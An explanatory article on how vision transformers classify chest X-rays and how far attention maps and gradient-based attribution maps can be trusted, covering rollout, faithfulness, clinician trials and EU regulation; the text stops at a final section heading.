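# Gradient-based attribution alongside attention maps in high-stakes vision models

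## How a vision transformer reaches a decision and what a heatmap can say about it

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes those lists over a series of layers. It then computes an output, such as a score for each disease it can detect. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which follows the machine-translation transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) as closely as possible. Researchers now train such networks on chest X-rays and other medical images.

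A vision transformer uses millions of learned numbers to turn pixels into a score, so developers often put a heatmap next to the prediction. This is a coloured overlay whose bright areas mark regions with high values. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the hope that a doctor who sees the brightness in the wrong part of the image will distrust the prediction. Whether that works depends on what the brightness measures. Attention maps and attribution maps can look the same on a screen, but an attention map shows weights that the network computes while producing its output, whereas an attribution map estimates how much each region contributed to one chosen output.

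### From an X-ray to a class score

One example is a ViT-B/16, a common size of vision transformer, processing a frontal chest X-ray. The B stands for "Base" and 16 is the patch width in pixels. The network has 12 layers and about 86 million learned parameters. The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, then usually copies the grey values into three channels because the network expects colour.

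Fourteen patches fit along each side, for a total of 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector called a token. The token also has 768 entries. (This match is a coincidence; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024.) If the original X-ray was 35 centimetres wide, each token covers an area 2.5 centimetres wide, so a map with one value per token is coarse, however smooth it looks after enlargement.

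The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because later operations would otherwise have no information about where each patch was in the image. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and starts with the same learned values for every patient. By the last layer, it must contain the information the network needs to classify the image.

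The 197 tokens then pass through the 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, and attention comes first. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. To update token *i*, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j*, itself included, and divides by the square root of 64. A function called softmax then converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one:

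$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output *o* is the average of the value vectors, using those weights. Queries and keys therefore determine how much each token's value vector contributes to the output. When the weight *a* is large, researchers write that token *i* "attends to" token *j*, but the phrase refers only to the size of the weight.

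Each such set of queries, keys and values is called a head. ViT-B/16 runs 12 heads in parallel in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all, and each head has its own learned matrices. For every image, each head produces a 197 by 197 table of attention weights, so a single X-ray yields about 5.6 million weights across all heads. An attention map has to reduce these to 196 values, and there are many ways to do this.

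The layer joins the 12 head outputs into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's previous vector. This addition, called a residual connection, lets the token keep its earlier content, so some information travels up the network without passing through any attention weight.

The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network. It expands each token to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768. It treats every token separately and moves nothing between patches, but it can strengthen, cancel or transform what attention has just brought in. A second residual connection adds its output to the token. Writing *X* for the whole set of tokens, LN for a normalization that rescales each vector, MSA for the 12 heads together and MLP for the feed-forward network, one layer is

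$$X' = X + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X_{\text{next}} = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(X'))$$

After the first layer, each token contains information from other patches as well as its own. By the twelfth layer, the token that started at the top of the left lung may hold information from the heart, the diaphragm or the edge of the film. Any heatmap that maps values from late layers back onto the starting positions is therefore harder to interpret.

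At the top, the network discards the patch tokens and keeps the class token's final vector, *y*. A last linear step gives each class *c* a score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$$

where *w* and *b* are learned. This raw score is the logit. Chapagai and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 of this kind with 14 logits, one for each finding, among them pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). They ran it on slightly larger images, which gave 400 patches. A sigmoid function squeezes each logit into a probability between 0 and 1, and the system flags the finding if the probability exceeds a threshold that the developers chose on separate data. The heatmaps in use here concern the logit. They leave the threshold out, although moving the threshold can reverse the decision while the map stays exactly as it was.

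### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a class score with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the score changes as that quantity changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient of the pneumonia logit with respect to one pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reasoning that most gradient heatmaps still rest on. Suppose that a classifier were linear, so that its score was a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight would then show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it:

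$$s_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here *I* is an image near the actual one, *I*₀, and the weights *w* are the gradient. A large entry in *w* marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the whole gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score rather than the probability because class probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of pneumonia can rise merely because the evidence for another class has dropped.

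On its way to the pixels, the backward pass also computes the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every internal quantity, including each of the 5.6 million attention weights. A positive gradient at the weight between the class token and a patch over the left lung means that slightly increasing that weight would raise the logit, while a negative gradient means that it would lower it. For a different finding, the gradients change, perhaps in sign, but the attention weights stay the same.

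A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a quantity, which is not quite the same as how much that quantity contributes. If the score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 4, the gradient is six times larger for *a*, but *a* contributes only 0.3 to the score while *b* contributes 2. Many methods therefore multiply the gradient by the quantity itself. The result still describes the network near one image, so it only estimates the effect of removing a whole region. A change that large can take the network well outside the range where the linear approximation holds.

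### Attention maps and attribution maps

An attention map overlays some of the softmax weights on the image, typically those from the class token to the patches. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, suggested that self-attention might make models easier to interpret. The weights are positive, sum to one, and each belongs to a position, so they can be read as shares of responsibility. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) describe this use of attention as a relevance score as common practice, but object that it ignores the values and all the other layers. Attention rollout includes more of the network by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers together, but it still uses only attention weights.

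To make an attribution map, someone first picks an output, such as the pneumothorax logit. The method then estimates how much each region of the image raised or lowered that output. Some methods use gradients to do this. Grad-CAM, for instance, uses them to weight the features in a late layer. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

A head's attention can be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction, as an example from late 2026 shows. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays. On an image with text in the corner, one head put 34.6 percent of its attention on a single patch of that text, compared with about half a percent per patch if attention were spread evenly. A map of this head shows one bright spot on the lettering. When they switched the head off in a version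 of the network trained to diagnose X-rays, the predicted label changed for 4.9 percent of images on which the head favoured the corner and 5.2 percent of the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. That may be so, but the figures also fit a classifier that made little use of the text. Their further tests, in which they painted the text out, establish that the lettering draws the attention but not whether it affects the diagnosis, which no attention map could show either.

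The two kinds of map also differ in whether they are class-specific, meaning that they change with the class being explained, or class-agnostic, meaning that they don't. In the network above, all 14 logits come from the same final class token after the same 12 layers of attention, so the attention map is identical for pneumonia, an enlarged heart, and a finding the network predicts to be absent. Chefer and colleagues make this point about attention rollout. They also call some methods class-agnostic that use a class score in their formula but in practice produce much the same map for every class, so using a gradient does not guarantee a class-specific map.

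*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers developed gradient methods on convolutional networks, the older image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture, and turned to attention when those methods proved less dependable on transformers. Attention weights require no extra computation but aren't linked to a particular class. Gradients supply that link, so researchers began to show the two together and later combined them.

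### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They were writing about language models, but the terms also apply to heatmaps, where faithfulness means how well the values match each region's real influence on the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

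A third property, localization, is how well the map overlaps a region that human experts have marked. It is the easiest property to measure. Chapagai and colleagues count a hit when the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline or box, while other scores use the whole map.

Some X-rays of a collapsed lung are taken after the patient already has a chest drain in place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a network can learn to detect the drain, which is conspicuous, instead of the collapse, which may be subtle. If a network had done this but its heatmap highlighted the collapsed part of the lung, a radiologist would find the heatmap convincing and it would pass a localization test. It would still be unfaithful, because the network did not use that region, and the people relying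 on it would have no warning that the network may miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no drain yet.

The opposite case has occurred with X-ray classifiers. Technicians place a small metal marker at the edge of the film to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a convolutional network trained to recognize the hospital relied heavily on them. In their data, 34.2 percent of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent from another, so knowing the hospital makes the diagnosis much easier to guess. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that heatmaps of COVID-19 classifiers highlighted such markers. When they swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the predictions shifted with the markers,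 and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

A map that highlights the marker is faithful, because the classifier did use the marker. It gives the doctor useful information, even though it scores badly for localization and the doctor may well dismiss it as a glitch. The swap distinguishes this case from the bright corner in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's attention head. Without the swap, the highlighted marker would only have been grounds for suspicion. There are other such shortcuts besides markers and drains. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical ink on skin photographs among the known ones.

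Localization is closer to a test of plausibility than its numerical score suggests, because it compares the heatmap with what an expert believes the model should have used. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human labels, and that it must work just as well when the model is wrong.

Even a careful heatmap gives each region only one number, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, presupposes that regions contribute independently. Radiologists judge an enlarged heart by its width relative to the chest, which no single patch can show. If a network computes something similar, the evidence lies in the relation between distant borders. A heatmap can highlight those borders but cannot show the comparison. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable when a few hundred values summarize millions of operations. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore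 want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than classify methods as faithful or unfaithful.

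## What a heatmap must establish before a consequential decision rests on it

A doctor may use a heatmap to check one prediction, a developer to look for shortcuts before release, a radiologist to find a lesion, and a public body to give someone a reason for a decision. A map good enough for one purpose can be useless for another, so asking whether a method "works" makes little sense before naming the use.

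### What each use requires

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a high pneumonia score and the doctor uses the heatmap to decide whether to believe it. The heatmap has to be class-specific and faithful for that X-ray, not just on average over a test set.

Above all, a heatmap must look different when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 of every 100 patients, and its maps look sensible for 80 of the 90 correct predictions and 8 of the 10 errors. A sensible-looking map then lowers the chance of an error only from 10 percent to about 9, which is too little to be of much use. If only 2 of the errors had sensible-looking maps, the chance would fall to 2.4 percent. Even a faithful map may not show such a difference, since a network can rely on the right part of the lung and still misclassify it. When a map misleads, the doctor either accepts a wrong diagnosis with more confidence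 or rejects a correct one.

Developers looking for shortcuts can read hundreds of maps, so they can tolerate random errors but not consistent ones. They need faithfulness more than localization, as with the metal markers. They also need class-specificity, because a chest drain might raise the score for a collapsed lung without affecting the other 13 findings. Missing a shortcut is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm takes only a few days of testing, while a missed shortcut reaches every hospital that installs the software.

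A heatmap used to find a lesion must reliably mark its location, because a radiologist who follows a misplaced bright spot may miss the nodule or sample healthy tissue. If the heatmap meets that requirement, the radiologist doesn't need to know how the classifier arrived at its score. The obvious alternative is a network trained to outline nodules, which developers can score directly against radiologists' outlines.

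A patient who is denied treatment partly because of an AI score may want to know why. A map offered as the reason must be faithful, class-specific and stable, meaning that it hardly changes when the image or software settings change in ways that shouldn't matter. Otherwise, a slightly different crop of the same X-ray could produce a different "reason" for the same decision. Even a stable, faithful map shows only where the evidence was, not what about that region affected the score. A wrong map may lead the patient to dispute the wrong point or drop a challenge that would have succeeded.

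### What happens when clinicians read heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases had no AI predictions, to establish a baseline, and six had predictions, three of them systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

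BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, specifies that the explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps, displayed when the AI score exceeded 50. It also describes one of the biases, in which the model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. It changed as follows, in percentage points:

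| AI model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes both no benefit and recovery of more than half of the loss. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would do about four points worse than with no AI.

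Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the trial, that the explanations did highlight irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If so, the maps showed a sign of the bias, but it didn't help the clinicians. They could not tell from brightness over the bones that the model was guessing from the patient's age, and a more faithful method would have highlighted the same place.

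*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some received only AI advice, and others also received explanations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1 percent without explanations and 83.8 percent with them. Both groups correctly identified 90.4 percent of diseased images, which implies that accuracy on healthy images rose from about 68 to 77 percent. The explanations seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more lesions.

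The two results may not conflict. A radiologist can see whether a highlighted spot contains a lesion, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' participants would have had to work out that the model's whole approach was unsound. Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI advice on how far a cancer has spread, support this reading. Explanations that let radiologists verify individual lesions exposed local errors but lacked the depth to justify the stage.

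Greater trust in an AI is no benefit if it extends to the AI's errors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly measured safety, for instance by including deliberate AI errors. Two of these found a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed effect and one no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians went along with 86 percent of the deliberately wrong classifications.

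The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but that count is less encouraging given what some of them compared. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, and the additional gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant. In the only real-time deployment among the eight studies that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

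Both studies with positive safety results used designs meant to keep people from accepting advice uncritically. One deliberately made the advice take more effort to use, and the other presented contrasting explanations for comparison. A heatmap version of the second design would need a separate map for each candidate diagnosis, which a class-agnostic attention map cannot provide.

The median study in this literature had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods they counted, 45 involved gradient-based methods and two involved attention maps. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether replacing an attention map with a gradient map changes what a clinician decides.

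*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports an experiment with 180 people who had no background in computer vision. Nine groups studied a bird classifier's predictions, each with one of eight kinds of explanation or none, and then judged which images the classifier would get right. The groups given heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group given no explanation. People did significantly better with explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on changes to the image that would have led to a different answer.

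Akula and Zhu call any heatmap "attention". Their classifier was a convolutional network with no transformer attention, and Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad were among the five methods that failed. The experiment is evidence against giving heatmaps to lay readers, though with about 20 people per group it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It doesn't bear on the choice between attention weights and gradients.

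### Whether explanation is the right safeguard

These results support the more radical position that hospitals should stop treating explanations as a safeguard and rely on testing. On this view, a well-tested classifier with no explanation is safer than a poorly tested one with a heatmap. A doctor needs to know whether the prediction is right, but a heatmap only highlights a region of the image. The doctor has to guess what the network found there and will tend to guess something medically reasonable, so the map can make the doctor more confident without adding information. Testing the classifier on patients from other hospitals measures how often it errs and for whom. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

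The main reply is that a test can expose a shortcut only if the test data include cases where the shortcut fails. If nearly every patient with a collapsed lung in every test hospital already has a drain, a model that only detects drains will score well. Someone has to suspect that the model relies on drains before they can assemble patients without one, and a heatmap can prompt that suspicion. A second reply is that an error rate describes a group of patients, while the doctor has to decide about one. That is true, but it justifies using a heatmap only if the doctor can use the map to tell right predictions from wrong ones, which the trial by Jabbour and colleagues puts in doubt.

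The objection is therefore strongest against using heatmaps at the bedside, where a busy clinician has a minute to interpret one. It is much weaker against using them in development, because a developer who sees a drain highlighted has weeks to investigate and can alter the images to test whether the drain affects the model's output.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires heatmaps. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act prescribes no particular explanation method. The Act requires that organizations using high-risk systems have enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the limitations and oversee the system effectively. Article 13 covers the information, and Article 14 covers human oversight. A heatmap may help a developer comply, but so may a clear account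 of the classifier's error rates.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment to the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I, including medical devices. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

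Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally cover an X-ray classifier regulated as a medical device. Where it does apply, a heatmap alone would be a poor explanation because it doesn't show how an official or a doctor used the score.

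Malcom and Smith report that US FDA guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The guidance is not binding, so it does not require developers to provide heatmaps.

### How researchers report their maps

Researchers have no rule for how much to rely on a heatmap, so they decide for themselves. In *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, Aşık, Yazıcı and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize torn shoulder tendons in 199 patients. They made Grad-CAM maps for the convolutional networks and attention maps for the vision transformers, but treated both "strictly as qualitative architectural checks" and based their conclusions on test results alone.

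That restraint is sensible, but masking the maps weakens even the qualitative check. The researchers masked out everything outside the body so that the maps would not highlight blank padding or the air around the shoulder. If a network had relied on something in that area, as the X-ray classifiers relied on metal markers, the masked map could not have shown it.

Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* that their transformer is more explainable than a convolutional network, but their ratings measure only localization. A radiologist who did not know which network had produced each map rated 150 of the transformer's attention maps of breast, lung and knee scans. Of these, 136 highlighted the correct slice and 57 pointed to the core of the lesion, though only 3 of the 50 knee maps pointed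 to the core. For Grad-CAM maps from the convolutional network, the counts were 37 and 0. The comparison changes both the network and the mapping method, so it cannot show which made the difference. The convolutional network was also a much weaker classifier on knees.

*Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention map to support a claim about biology. The researchers trained a vision transformer to estimate age from photographs of the retina, using 71,343 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and reached an average error of 2.85 years. They also trained separate models for women and men, and concluded that in women both the model's attention and the genetic results suggest a greater role for the retina's blood vessels. The genetic evidence does not depend on the attention map, but the attention evidence needs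 a further test, such as blurring the vessels in the photographs and measuring how much the error grows in each sex.

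## Computing an attention map and what it leaves out

An attention map needs almost no calculation beyond what the network has already done. A last-layer map uses only the attention weights in the final layer, while attention rollout uses those in every layer.

### From attention weights to a heatmap

To make a last-layer map for the ViT-B/16 described earlier, the software takes the class token's row in the final layer's attention tables, averages it over the 12 heads and drops the class token's weight on itself. It arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid, which it enlarges to the size of the X-ray. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. For networks that have no class token, such as the Swin transformer, the paper averages over all the rows instead.

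Averaging can hide a head that behaves differently from the rest. If one head puts 0.6 of its attention on a nodule and the other 11 put none there, the average is 0.05. Colouring can also exaggerate small differences, because software often stretches the values so that the lowest is dark and the highest is fully bright. A map that runs from 0.004 to 0.006 can then show as much contrast as one that runs from 0 to 0.5.

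A last-layer map also leaves out the mixing of tokens in the first 11 layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) designed attention rollout to correct for this in language models. Researchers then extended it to images, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes.

Rollout tracks how the content of each original patch spreads from token to token. If we ignore the learned matrices, attention and the residual connection together turn the tokens *V* into *V* + *AV*, or (*A* + *I*)*V*. Here *A* is the table of attention weights averaged over heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. Each row of *A* + *I* sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it. They then multiply the layers together:

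$$R_L = \tfrac12\,(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The class token's row of the final *R* is the map.

Take a network with two layers, a class token and two patches, in that order. In layer 1 the class token's attention is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the first patch's is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the second patch's is (0, 0.1, 0.9). Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

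In layer 2 the class token's attention is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which becomes (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Multiplying this row by *R*₁ gives the rollout, (0.36, 0.375, 0.265). The first patch's value, for example, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.375.

Last-layer attention gives the two patches 0.5 and 0.3, a ratio of 1.67. Rollout gives them 0.375 and 0.265, a ratio of 1.42, so its map is flatter. A quarter of the first patch's token content comes from the second patch by the time the class token attends to it in layer 2, and rollout attributes that share to the second patch.

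The result depends heavily on the identity term. Without it, multiplying the two attention tables gives (0.04, 0.40, 0.56), and the second patch scores highest. Halving *A* + *I* assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to every token in every layer, which nothing in the network ensures. Rollout also assumes that tokens mix linearly, and it skips the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads information, not a record of how the tokens change.

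Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage was smaller when they compared both methods with input gradients, where the correlations were 0.46 for last-layer attention and 0.54 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a larger and more realistic language model tested on the sentiment of film reviews, both correlations with the gradients were close to zero, at 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

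Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input to the final token. It matched the word-replacement effects better than rollout in the middle layers and equally well at the top. But the number of steps it takes grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. For 197 tokens and 12 layers, those growth rates imply that attention flow takes several hundred thousand times as many steps as rollout. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason.

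### What the weights leave out

Suppose a very small classifier for X-rays has one layer, one head and no feed-forward part. Its class token puts 0.2 of its attention on a lesion, 0.5 on a text marker in the corner, 0.3 on the background, and none on itself. The "disease" score is then a weighted sum over the three regions:

$$s = \sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

The term in brackets is how much region *j* raises or lowers the score per unit of attention. It depends on the region's value vector *v* and the classifier's learned weights *w*.

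| Region | Attention | Push per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Text marker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Background | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The score is 0.4. An attention map would show the marker as brightest and the lesion as dimmest, although the lesion contributes six times as much as the marker. A developer who saw this map would suspect that the model uses the marker as a shortcut, when it barely does. In this example, ranking the regions by attention weight gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the size of their contributions.

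An attention map can be misleading because it omits the value vectors. A head can give half its attention weight to a token whose value vector barely affects the model's output score.

The map also lacks a sign, because softmax produces only positive weights. The background lowers the disease score, yet it appears brighter than the lesion. Abnar and Zuidema's grammar example has the same problem. The singular noun "article" is evidence for the right answer and the plural noun "systems" is a distraction, but rollout gave both words high weights.

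The map is also class-agnostic, so it can mislead for one class and not for another. Suppose the same network also scored fractures, with pushes of −1 for the lesion, 2 for the marker and 0 for the background. The fracture score would be 0.8, and the map would not mislead for this class, because its brightest region, the marker, would be the only one that raised the score.

A full-size network also has feed-forward layers, and attention weights don't capture how these layers change the information they receive from attention. The numbers above are invented, so they show only that attention and contribution can differ. Researchers in natural language processing were the first to ask how often they differ in trained networks.

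### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers were using attention weights to highlight influential words before vision transformers existed. Their text classifiers were usually recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running summary after each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these summaries.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. To check for agreement, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across their data sets, average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to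 0.44 for deletion. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.48–0.84.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. For many texts, they could also find very different weights that gave practically the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative ones emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. But when a classifier had found signs of diabetes in a patient's discharge summary, shuffling the weights did change its prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telling words decide those cases.

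In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) measured more directly how attention weights affect decisions. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest attention usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of the documents, neither removal changed their main model's decision.

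They then removed items in ranked order until the decision flipped, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required far fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often did slightly better. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

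Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A prediction may have several adequate explanations, so finding another doesn't refute the first.

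They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On a task of sorting news articles, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights could hardly make a difference there. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed the attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped it. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original recurrent network. It scored 0.503 with alternative weights from a whole network trained to differ from the original. The alternative weights also did much worse than the originals on the two sentiment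 tasks, but did equally well on a task about anaemia.

This reply refutes the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but gives much less support to the claim that they rank the inputs correctly. A weight can help another network find useful words and still be a poor measure of how much each word affected one prediction. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments address that question, and their results favour gradients. The weak correlations with gradients count less against attention than they first appear to, because gradients are not ground truth either. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites later work that found little agreement among attribution methods.

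Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation. The goal in most of the debate's papers was to tell a developer which inputs mattered most for a prediction. Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods are designed for this, and they typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention describes one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova concede that these methods also have faults, and they consider the role of attention worth researching. They argue that attention became an explanation largely because it happens to supply one number per input.

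### What carries over to transformers

Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and self-attention could behave differently. Vision transformers use both, so the percentages above are not precise estimates for them.

The problem with mixing carries over to vision transformers and probably gets worse. Attention was most misleading where an earlier part of the network had already mixed information among the words. In a ViT-B/16, 11 layers mix information among the patches before the final layer. Attention maps also still omit the value vectors, sign and class, because these omissions follow from the attention formula, not the type of network.

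The finding that attention hardly matters in recurrent networks applies much less well to vision transformers. A recurrent network can move information between words without attention, so its attention layer can be close to redundant. In a standard vision transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between patches, so the network needs it. Even so, the final class-token row may still be a poor summary of what 144 heads have done.

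*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports similar evidence from a transformer language model that was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word received an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The weights were therefore nearly the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. The paper describes attention as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

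### How often the brightest region counts against the prediction

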